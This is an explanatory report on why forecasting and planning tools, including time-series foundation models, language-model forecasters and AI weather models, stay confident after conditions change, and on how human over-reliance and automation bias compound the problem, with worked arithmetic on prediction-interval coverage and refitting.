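# Over-trust in forecasting and planning tools when conditions change, and how people can keep control

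## What forecasting and planning tools do, and what a change in conditions means

A forecasting tool is a procedure, usually a computer program, that uses data about the past to estimate a future quantity or the chance of a future event. A planning tool works out what to do about it, such as how much stock to order, how many nurses to roster or which power stations to run tomorrow. *Forecasting*, a long review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), lists managers, public officials and investors among the people whose decisions forecasts inform. Forecasting methods range from exponential smoothing, a weighted average that gives recent observations more weight, to neural networks. Language models, which generate text after training on very large amounts of it, can also do either job when asked for a probability or a schedule.

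All of these methods draw on the past, and they work to the extent that the future resembles it. When conditions change, a tool can keep producing recommendations that look as exact as before but are wrong, and its users may keep following them. Describing this problem requires terms from both statistics and the psychology of automation, which occasionally use the same word for different things.

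### From data to decision

Suppose a shop orders one product every week. A forecasting program uses past sales to produce a single figure for next week, called the point forecast, say 100 units. Actual sales will probably differ, so a good program also gives a range, such as about 80 to 120. A planning program then combines the forecast with the stock on hand, the delivery schedule, and the cost of a lost sale compared with that of an unsold unit, and proposes an order. The manager approves the order, changes it or rejects it. The order screen may show only the proposed order, in which case the manager can't use the range to make that decision.

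*Forecasting, planning and goals*, a section of an OTexts online textbook, separates three things that businesses often confuse. A forecast predicts what will happen as accurately as the available information allows, a goal is what somebody would like to happen, and a plan is the set of actions meant to bring the two together. A sales target of 130 units is therefore no evidence that the shop will sell 130. Separating the three also helps to locate mistakes. A bad order can come from a sound forecast and a wrong figure for the cost of unsold stock, or from a sensible planning rule and a forecast that no longer fits, and fixing one of these problems does not fix the other. The section also counts knowledge of coming events as part of the information behind a forecast. If the manager knows that the street will close for roadworks next month, the forecast should include this even though it isn't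 in the sales records.

The shop's software has so far only given advice, but it could instead send the order to the supplier by itself. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people do or do not rely on machines, defines automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes", so a firm can automate any stage of the chain and leave the rest to people. It can also automate a stage partially, for example by having an order go out at noon unless the manager stops it. A person who receives advice can catch an error before anything happens. If the software acts automatically, someone has to be watching and able to intervene, or the error will go unnoticed until the delivery arrives.

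### What a statement of uncertainty promises

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%. The usual calculation needs a forecast and a standard deviation, which measures how widely results scatter around their average. If the scatter follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), a 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the forecast. For a shop with a forecast of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, that gives

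100 ± 1.96 × 10, or 80.4 to 119.6 units.

An 80% interval uses a multiplier of 1.28 and runs from 87.2 to 112.8. It is narrower because it promises less.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, the definition used in *Time Series based Ensemble Model Output Statistics for Temperature Forecasts Postprocessing* (2024), a paper on weather forecasts. Over a hundred ordinary weeks, the shop should see about 95 outcomes inside its 95% interval and about five outside, so a single miss is little evidence of a problem.

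Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated tool gives a 70% chance of rain on many different days, it rains on about 70% of them. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, since a tool that predicted sales of "between 0 and 1,000 units" every week would almost never be wrong but would help nobody. Forecasters therefore also want sharpness, meaning narrow ranges. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) describes the opposite extreme, a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, which is as sharp as possible but probably badly calibrated.

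*On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) quotes the statisticians Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, who call calibration "a joint property of the predictions and the values that materialize", whereas sharpness is a property of the forecasts only. A manager can therefore see at a glance that an interval is narrow, but checking whether it is calibrated requires comparing forecasts with outcomes over many weeks, and the result describes only those weeks. The "95%" label stays on the screen even if coverage later changes, because the interval is calculated on the assumption that the model still fits.

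Forecast intervals can contain the outcome far less often than their stated rate. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026) discusses nominal 95% intervals that contained the outcome in only about 66% of cases, and calls a gap of that size a "deployment blocker" wherever people use such forecasts to make decisions. Electricity grid operators who set their reserves by those intervals would run short far more often than planned. Poor coverage does not prove that conditions have changed, since a badly built tool can miss this often even when conditions are stable.

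### How conditions change

A change in conditions, or shift, is a difference between the situation for which somebody built a tool and the one in which people use it. Machine-learning researchers describe it with two letters: X for the inputs a model receives and Y for the outcome it should predict. The frequency of every combination of the two is a product,

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X),

where P(X) is how often each input turns up and P(Y | X) is how likely each outcome is once the input is known. Either factor can change while the other stays put, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, sets out.

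**The inputs change.** *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. It must still recognize pedestrians, but the brightness and contrast of the images are very different. This kind of change is called covariate shift, and the night images are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. What the model learned from daytime images may still hold at night, but the daytime data cannot show whether it does.

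**The relation between inputs and outcome changes.** A traffic-light controller counts the cars in each lane and predicts how the queues will develop. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) points out that when traffic patterns change, the same count can lead to very different queues. The count may look ordinary, so someone who checks only the inputs would not notice the change. Researchers call this concept shift or concept drift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* considers it perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, is what such a model is built to estimate.

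**The average level jumps.** When a household buys an electric car, its average daily electricity use rises and stays higher. This is a level shift, a lasting jump in the average of the quantity the tool forecasts. Econometricians call it a location shift. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future* (2019), contrast it with an outlier, a passing disturbance such as a weekend with guests. Ignoring an outlier usually does little harm, because the old average soon applies again. Ignoring a level shift is far more serious, because the old average no longer applies and forecasts that return to it will miss in the same direction every time.

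The level shift may be the most damaging of these, at least in economics. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) argue in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that a flawed model alone rarely makes forecasts fail badly, but breaks in the data do, above all level shifts. The errors can be very large. In Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Castle and Hendry cite the Bank of England's November 2021 forecast of 3.4% inflation for the end of 2022, when the outcome was 9.2%. Slow changes also do harm. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, kept predicting productivity growth at the earlier rate long after growth had slowed. Castle and Hendry note that this change in trend was hard to see at the time.

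Many machine-learning papers list "label shift" where this report lists a level shift. The two overlap but are not the same. In label shift, outcomes become more or less frequent while the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. In a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but the symptoms of flu do not change. A level shift means only that the average has moved and stayed at its new level, for whatever reason. The type of shift can even depend on the tool. If a new housing estate opens near a shop, a program that has the local population among its inputs may cope, because the change appears in those inputs. In a program that uses only past sales, the same event appears as an unexplained jump in the average. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the machine-learning classification to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include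 today's language models, so a tool's size and breadth do not exempt it from the problem.

### Trust, reliance and checking

How a change in conditions affects a decision depends on the person who receives the recommendation. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the result is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the advice. The two often go together, but a manager who doubts the ordering software may still approve its order because the deadline is in five minutes, and an operator who trusts a system may not have time to switch it on. A questionnaire about trust is therefore poor evidence of what people will do.

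Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the tool can currently do. Lee and See call a good match between trust and capability "calibration", a sense of the word unrelated to prediction intervals. A person can begin to over-trust a tool without changing their mind, because the tool's capability can fall while their trust stays the same. If demand changes over the weekend, a manager whose confidence in the tool was well founded on Friday may have too much of it on Monday. Lee and See also describe trust with low "resolution", where large differences in what a system can do produce only small differences in how much people trust it. A person with low-resolution trust would barely react to a sharp loss of accuracy, even after noticing it.

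*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives the usual definitions: over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Lee and See describe real cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious of their tools will replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

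These definitions are hard to apply. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that in about ten, researchers only count how often people follow wrong advice and ignore right advice. If the shop's manager would have ordered too little anyway, and the software proposes the same amount, they would count this as over-reliance even though the advice changed nothing. Ten of the studies use a stricter method, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The person decides before seeing the advice, and the researchers score only the cases in which either that first decision or the advice was right, but not both. Forecasts are also hard to classify as right or wrong, because a forecast of 100 units is hardly ever exactly right. "Wrong" has to mean too far off for the decision at hand, and a miss of eight units may matter to a baker but not to a seller of batteries.

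Two habits make over-reliance more likely. The first is automation bias, which means using the tool's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept an automated system's guidance and stop looking for confirmation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* divides the resulting errors into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong alert. The second habit is complacency, which means checking too little. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a mistake when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of their shift.

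The two habits overlap, and researchers do not always distinguish them. In the shop, a manager who treats the proposed order as sufficient proof of what customers want, and never looks at the shelves, shows automation bias. A manager who stopped opening the weekly report of forecast errors after a good year shows complacency. Neither is simply lazy, because checking a reliable tool less often than an unreliable one is a reasonable use of time until conditions change.

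### The shop example

The following case is invented, with round numbers, so that the arithmetic stays easy to follow.

A shop sells one product. Weekly demand, meaning the number of units customers want to buy, follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The shop's forecasting tool has data only from past weeks. It forecasts 100 units for each coming week, with a 95% prediction interval of 80.4 to 119.6, and the planning software bases its proposed order on that forecast.

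Then a competitor around the corner closes for good. From that week on, demand averages 140 units, still with a standard deviation of 10. The tool has no input that records the closure, and nobody has refitted it or changed its settings, so it still forecasts 100. On Monday morning the manager opens the order screen, which looks the same as it did the week before.

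## Why a tool stays confident after conditions change

The order screen looks unchanged that Monday because the tool has no new data. It calculated its standard deviation of 10 by comparing earlier forecasts with actual sales, all from before the competitor closed. The interval of 80.4 to 119.6 units therefore reflects the size of the tool's errors before the closure.

### What the old interval covers after a jump

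Call the forecast f, the standard deviation s and the size of the jump d. The interval runs from f − 1.96s to f + 1.96s, but demand now scatters around f + d. Measured in standard deviations from the new average, the top of the interval lies at 1.96 − d/s and the bottom at −1.96 − d/s. Statisticians write Φ(z) for the probability that a value from the bell curve is less than z standard deviations above the average. Coverage is the probability of landing between the two ends:

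Φ(1.96 − d/s) − Φ(−1.96 − d/s).

Without a jump, coverage is 95%. In the shop, d is 40 and s is 10, so coverage is Φ(−2.04) − Φ(−5.96), or about 2%, which means that roughly one week in fifty will fall inside the range.

Smaller jumps do less damage but are harder to notice. A jump of one standard deviation reduces coverage to 83%, a jump of two reduces it to 48%, and a jump of three reduces it to 15%. At 83%, the manager would see a miss about every six weeks instead of every twenty, and could spend months attributing the extra misses to bad luck.

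A tool's prediction intervals can narrow while its errors grow. *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?* (2026) reports a case from university admissions, where a reform changed the rules in 2025. The forecasters used conformal intervals, whose width is based on the model's errors on earlier cases, in this case those from 2024. The share of outcomes that fell within the 90% intervals dropped from 89.3% to 74.6%. The average error rose by more than 60%, yet the average interval became about a fifth narrower. The width depended partly on how closely programmes had filled their places the year before. Because 2024 had been unusually orderly, the model produced narrow intervals for 2025, the year of the reform.

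### How slowly refitting repairs the error

The obvious remedy is to refit the tool on newer data, but the old data stay in the calculation for a while. Suppose the shop's forecast is the average of the last 52 weeks, which the software recalculates every week. Ten weeks after the closure, it averages 42 weeks at the old level and ten at the new one:

(42 × 100 + 10 × 140) / 52 = 107.7.

The forecast is still about 32 units too low and will take a full year to catch up. Exponential smoothing is faster. With a weight of 0.2, each new forecast is 0.2 times the latest sales plus 0.8 times the previous forecast, so the gap shrinks by a fifth each week. After ten weeks the shortfall is 40 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 4 units.

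*Position* (2026), a critique of large general-purpose forecasting models, proposes judging tools by their time to recovery, the number of observations after a break before a model's error returns to its earlier level. If a forecast counts as recovered once it is within five units of the new average, the 52-week average takes 46 weeks to recover and exponential smoothing takes ten.

A higher weight would be even faster, but it would also make the forecast respond more to random ups and downs in sales. In a stable period, this random variation makes the smoothed forecast fluctuate with a standard deviation of s × √(w/(2 − w)), where w is the weight. The table applies this to the shop. Its last column shows what happens if a street festival lifts sales to 180 for one week and demand then returns to 100.

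| Forecasting rule | Average shortfall 2 weeks after the jump | Average shortfall 10 weeks after the jump | Fluctuation of the forecast in stable times (standard deviation) | Rise in the forecast after one festival week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 52 weeks | 38.5 | 32.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Smoothing, weight 0.2 | 25.6 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 16 |
| Smoothing, weight 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.04 | 5.8 | 40 |
| Last week's sales | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 80 |

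No rule does best in every column. After one week of high sales, it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether a festival or a closure caused them, though a manager who has walked past the closed shop knows. Without that knowledge, the best weight depends on which cause is more common.

The interval's coverage can recover before the forecast does. If the software also recalculates the standard deviation from the last 52 weeks, it treats the shift between the two levels as extra scatter. Ten weeks after the closure, the standard deviation it calculates is about 19 instead of 10, and the interval, now about 71 to 144, covers about 67% of outcomes. After 26 weeks, the interval is about 76 to 164 and covers 99%, although the forecast is still 20 units too low. A manager who checked only coverage would conclude that the tool had become rather cautious, even though it was still proposing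 too small an order every week.

### Level shifts and forecast failure in economics

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry built a general account of forecast failure on this kind of error, notably in their book *Forecasting Non-Stationary Economic Time Series* (1999). It explains why level shifts do more harm than most flaws in a model. A missing variable or a slightly wrong coefficient also made past forecasts worse, so the past errors already reflect it and the interval is wide enough to allow for it. The past errors do not reflect a level shift that has yet to happen.

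Many economic models contain a term that pulls the forecast back towards a long-run average. In stable times the term is useful, because an unusually high quarter is often followed by a more normal one. After a level shift, it makes forecasts worse by pulling every one towards the old average, and refitting the model removes this pull only gradually.

Clements and Hendry recommend two simple repairs. Intercept correction adds the model's recent error to its next forecast. If the shop sells 143 units in the first week after the closure, the error is 43, and the corrected forecast for the following week is 100 + 43 = 143. Differencing means forecasting the change from one period to the next instead of the level. The shop has no reason to expect sales to rise or fall, so it forecasts no change, which also gives 143. In larger models the results differ, because intercept correction keeps the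 model's other predictions, such as the effect of a price cut.

Both repairs work only after at least one bad miss, and both carry that week's noise into the next forecast. In stable times, using last week's sales as the forecast gives errors with a standard deviation of about 14 units instead of 10. Forecasters can reduce this noise by averaging several recent errors, but the forecast then responds more slowly to change. After a break, a crude rule that follows the data may forecast better than a model chosen because it explains the economy well.

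### Classifiers far from their training data

With classifiers, which sort cases into categories, stated confidence may rise as a case becomes less like the training data.

A hypothetical program predicts from the day's temperature whether an ice-cream stall will sell out, using data from days between 10 and 25 °C. It calculates a score, 0.4 × (temperature − 20), and converts it into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). At 25 °C the score is 2 and the probability of selling out is 88%. At 40 °C the score is 8 and the probability is 99.97%, although the program has no data on such hot days, when customers might well stay indoors. The formula gives more certain predictions the further the temperature is from 20 °C, where the probability is 50%, even when the temperature is outside the range of the data.

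Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network has the same property. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a straight-line formula within each. An input that moves far enough in one direction eventually stays in a single region, where the differences between the categories' scores generally keep growing, so the classifier's confidence approaches 100% even if the input is meaningless. The researchers also trained networks to give low confidence on images of pure noise. This lowered confidence on many unfamiliar images, but the proof still applies to inputs far enough from the training data.

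The proof concerns extreme inputs, but Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues measured more ordinary shifts in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, also from 2019. They rotated handwritten digits and made photographs progressively more blurred or noisy, then compared the classifiers' confidence with their accuracy. As the distortion increased, both accuracy and calibration got worse. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number that developers choose using held-out data. It worked well under the original conditions but much less well under strong shift. Averaging several separately trained networks worked best under shift, though it also got worse. Good calibration on ordinary test data was therefore weak evidence of good calibration after a change.

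### Tests of time-series models in 2025 and 2026

Those results are seven years old, and many forecasters now use time-series foundation models. These large networks are trained on many series and can forecast a new one without further training. Such a model might handle a jump better, because its training data contain jumps in other series.

The evidence from ordinary test data is fairly encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared five foundation models with two older methods on six datasets, including shop sales, blood glucose and crime. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was mostly near or below five percentage points for the foundation models, smaller than for the older methods. The foundation models also showed no general tendency towards overconfidence.

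*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 datasets and calls miscalibration widespread. This conclusion is harsher than the earlier study's, but Chronos-Bolt and TiRex, which appear in both, again had an average gap of about five points. The later study included weaker models, such as Sundial, whose 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. It also found that when the Moirai-Small model forecast peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below a value that only 10% should have fallen below. Errors in the opposite direction at low pollution levels hid much of this in the overall figure, which would have misled someone planning for peaks.

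Developers can correct a finished model's probabilities by comparing its past forecasts with outcomes. In the same study, the standard correction method cut the overall calibration error by 37% when the researchers fitted it on the earliest forecasts and tested it on later ones, and by 67% when they fitted it on data drawn at random from the whole period. The lower figure is the relevant one for real users, who have only past data. The difference suggests that even in these ordinary datasets the past did not fully represent what came later.

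A tool's good record on one kind of series is also weak evidence that it will do well on another. In *ISOMORPH* (2026), a simulated supply chain, the 80% intervals of the forecasting model TimesFM contained between 76% and 80% of outcomes for customer demand. On another series from the same simulation, they contained between 30% and 91% of outcomes, depending on how far ahead the model forecast.

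Unlike these studies, *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) isolates a sudden change, using artificial data. The level of each series jumps by ten standard deviations of the noise after 70% of the history, and each method then forecasts the 12 steps that follow the history. The 80% intervals from TimesFM-3, which Google Research released in August 2026, contained between 83% and 89% of the actual values. Those from the classical methods were about twice as wide and contained 97% to nearly 100%, because the jump inflated the methods' estimate of the scatter, as it does in the shop's 52-week calculation.

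This is good evidence that a foundation model can adapt to a jump without making its forecast ranges excessively wide, but it doesn't show how well the model would forecast the first Monday after the closure. The researchers deliberately placed the jump inside the history, since no method can forecast one that comes afterwards, and even their shortest series contained about seven observations at the new level. On other kinds of series, TimesFM-3's coverage fell as low as 58%.

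When conditions change, the models seem to fail much as older ones do. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) tested a pretrained model on the spread of a disease before and after changes in government policy. Forecasts made just before a change continued the old trend into the new period, and accuracy recovered as new observations came in. When the researchers gave the model the date of the change, its forecasts improved, especially for the steps that spanned the change. In the shop, the equivalent would be an input for the competitor's closing date.

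Economic data show a similar pattern, though the samples are much smaller. *Methodological Insights into Structural Causal Modelling and Uncertainty-Aware Forecasting for Economic Indicators* (2025) found that 90% intervals from the Chronos model contained about 81% of 42 observations. That is eight misses where about four would be expected, a difference that could still be due to chance. The paper also reports that the model had difficulty around 2001, the financial crisis and the pandemic, and that its intervals widened only after the shocks. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), errors doubled in some cases during the pandemic, although Chronos and Moirai held up better than the other models. Persistence, a rule that repeats the last value, fell to the bottom of the ranking. This rule works well after a lasting jump, but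 the pandemic brought a plunge and then a rebound, and the rule would have been one step behind both times.

### Language models as forecasters

A language model can estimate the chance of events for which no long series of numbers exists, such as an election or a court ruling. Its training text ends at a date called the training cutoff and includes nothing that happened later. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), the cutoff a company declares can be wrong by months or even years, and a single model can have several partial cutoffs because developers add text at different stages of training. So a user may not know which recent changes the training text covers.

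A statistical tool calculates its interval from past errors, whereas a language model writes "70%" as text, one fragment at a time, like the rest of its answer. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) gives a typical set of instructions, in which the model has to rephrase the question, list reasons for "no" and for "yes", rate their strength, weigh them and write down a first probability before reconsidering. No formula connects the resulting number to how often earlier forecasts of 70% came true. The number may still be well calibrated, but establishing that requires comparing forecasts with outcomes.

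Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared language models' forecasts with actual outcomes on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The models saw only the question and could not search for news. Their forecasts were graded by Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On questions settled in mid-2025 or later, four of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always answering with the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. The Claude models therefore added some information, but not much, and a small Qwen model did worse than the constant answer.

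If the models had simply remembered the answers to earlier questions, their scores should have collapsed on later ones, but they did not. However, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on prediction-market questions about events after their training. Li and colleagues report systematic overconfidence, with most models doing worse than if they had given the same answer to every question.

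These tests understate what current systems can do, because the best ones search for information. Cassi AI's system, which leads the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench comparison, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. Searching gives a model information newer than its training text, but *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* found that adding recent news sometimes made forecasts worse, for instance when a model gave too much weight to a rumour.

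AI forecasts have quickly become more accurate. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments (lower scores are better). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Both were still far from perfect. On an index in Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the best specialised systems scored 68.8 and superforecasters 68.9.

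The human figure is the weak point of this comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more strongly, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the outcome. Dominus (2026) raises another problem. Entrants receive the current market price for questions from betting and forecasting sites, and by August 2026 none had beaten that price by more than chance could explain. A system could score well on these questions by staying close to the price.

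Direct contests avoid the problem of the old baseline and also show a close race. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, in September 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes another Metaculus contest, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. That margin, down from about 20 points a year earlier, is far too small to be significant. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so the best bots' result is a poor guide to how an average bot performs.

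On ordinary questions, the best systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters. Equal accuracy does not prove good calibration, because an overall score also depends on how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. These contests also don't report separate results for questions where an old pattern had just broken. Planners also need answers to conditional questions, such as how sales would change if the shop raised its price. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from around late 2025 in which the models did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article said the best systems had probably improved since then but were still behind superforecasters.

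## How AI weather models perform in record-breaking conditions

Researchers can use weather data to test forecasting models in conditions beyond past experience. A record temperature is higher or lower than any in the earlier data for that place, and thousands occur every year. Hot records over land now occur several times more often than they would in a stable climate. People also need good forecasts most on record-breaking days, because they have prepared for the weather they know.

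Weather services can also compare two kinds of model. A physics-based model solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and these equations work the same way in record-breaking conditions. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how conditions tend to develop, so it might be less accurate when conditions fall outside the range of that past weather.

### The evidence that AI models underestimate records

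*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four produce a single value for each place and time.

The researchers took their records from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model and divides the world into cells a quarter of a degree wide. For each land cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017, roughly the period the AI models had learned from. They counted any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond those limits as a record. Because each month had its own limits, a mild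 January day could be a heat record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many cells and at many times, so these totals are not counts of separate events.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three AI models forecast wind better. In record-breaking conditions, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The AI forecasts were generally too cool during record heat and too warm during record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft upper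 limit near the most extreme value in the training data.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, with records from 1979 to 2019. ERA5 contained 7,754 heat records, and the AI models should have forecast about that many. Two days ahead, they forecast between 3,888 and 4,728, or 50% to 61%. For wind, they forecast 41% to 50% of the number of records that occurred, and ten days ahead FuXi forecast only 38 wind records where ERA5 had 2,676. Two days ahead, the AI models' typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 1.0 to 1.1 °C across all weather and 1.4 to 1.5 °C on heat records.

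### Why a correct forecast can look too low

Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute that growing errors are evidence of a limit in the models. Developers usually train single-value AI models to minimize squared error, and the forecast that does this best is the average of the possible outcomes. That average will look too low if someone checks it only on days that turned out extreme.

Suppose that, given everything known today, Thursday's temperature follows a bell curve with an average of 30 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. The best single-value forecast is 30. Now take many days like this and keep only those that turned out above 40 °C, which is two standard deviations above the average. The average temperature on the days that remain is

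30 + 5 × φ(2) / (1 − Φ(2)) = 30 + 5 × 0.05399 / 0.02275 = 41.9 °C,

where φ(2) is the height of the standard bell curve at two standard deviations and 1 − Φ(2) is the probability of exceeding that point. The forecast of 30 appears to be 11.9 °C too low, although nobody with the same information could have made a better one. A higher limit makes it look worse still.

| Days kept | Share of all days | Average temperature on these days | Apparent shortfall of the correct forecast |
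|---|---|---|---|
| Above 35 °C | 15.9% | 37.6 °C | 7.6 °C |
| Above 40 °C | 2.3% | 41.9 °C | 11.9 °C |
| Above 45 °C | 0.13% | 46.4 °C | 16.4 °C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly, much as Zhang and colleagues observed, but here the forecast has no upper limit. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that raising the limit never reduces the apparent shortfall of an ideal average forecast.

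Checking forecasts only on extreme days also rewards exaggeration. Someone who forecast 41.9 °C for each of these Thursdays would have a typical error of 1.7 °C on the days above 40 °C, compared with 12.0 °C for the correct forecast. Over all the Thursdays, the typical error would be 12.9 °C for the exaggerated forecast and 5 °C for the correct one. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

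This objection weakens the claim about an upper limit but does not by itself explain why HRES did better. If a physics-based model's forecasts were random draws from the same bell curve, they would also average 30 °C on the days above 40 °C. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information, a tendency to forecast extremes too often, or reference data that favored it.

To avoid the dilemma, Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. It also did better than GraphCast when they counted false alarms as well as missed records.

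### Misses and false alarms

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) examined the same question using forecasts for 2022. Zhang also led the April study. The researchers compared HRES with three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and the newer Aurora, using ECMWF's analysis as the reference for all four. An analysis is a weather centre's best estimate of current conditions, from which it starts a forecast.

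Their miss and false-alarm rates convert into the following numbers for every 100 records that occurred, over lead times from one to ten days.

| Model | Heat: records forecast correctly | Heat: false alarms | Cold: records forecast correctly | Cold: false alarms | Wind: records forecast correctly | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 99 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 62 |
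| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

HRES correctly forecast many more records of every kind than Aurora, but most of its heat and wind warnings were false alarms. Aurora raised few false alarms but missed nine out of ten wind records. Which model is better depends on how heavily a score counts misses and false alarms.

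When Biegert and colleagues measured errors only where a record had occurred, HRES generally came first, as in the April study. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times. However, this score penalizes false alarms more heavily than misses. If the forecast is two degrees below the old record and the outcome is two degrees above it, the penalty is 4. If the forecast is two degrees above and the outcome is two degrees below, the penalty is 12, even though the forecast is off by four degrees in both cases. For many public warnings, people would want misses to be penalized more heavily than false alarms.

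A third approach statistically corrects each model's forecasts before scoring them, which shows how much useful information they contain. With this correction, the differences between models were much smaller, and HRES no longer consistently came first. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026) used this method and found that AI models had more potential than physics-based ones in most cases. This is only potential, because the correction uses the same outcomes used to judge the forecasts, whereas a forecaster would have to make the correction before knowing the outcomes.

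### Single values and probabilities

Unlike a single-value forecast, a probabilistic model can give the chance of a record, because it produces an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts called members. If 10 of 50 members exceed the old record, the forecast probability is 20%.

Zhang and colleagues did not test probabilistic AI models, but expected them to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved in the study, said the three AI models it tested belong to an "older generation". Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models, according to Physics World.

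*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. The researchers scored forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. They also included a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, which is closer to what weather services issue.

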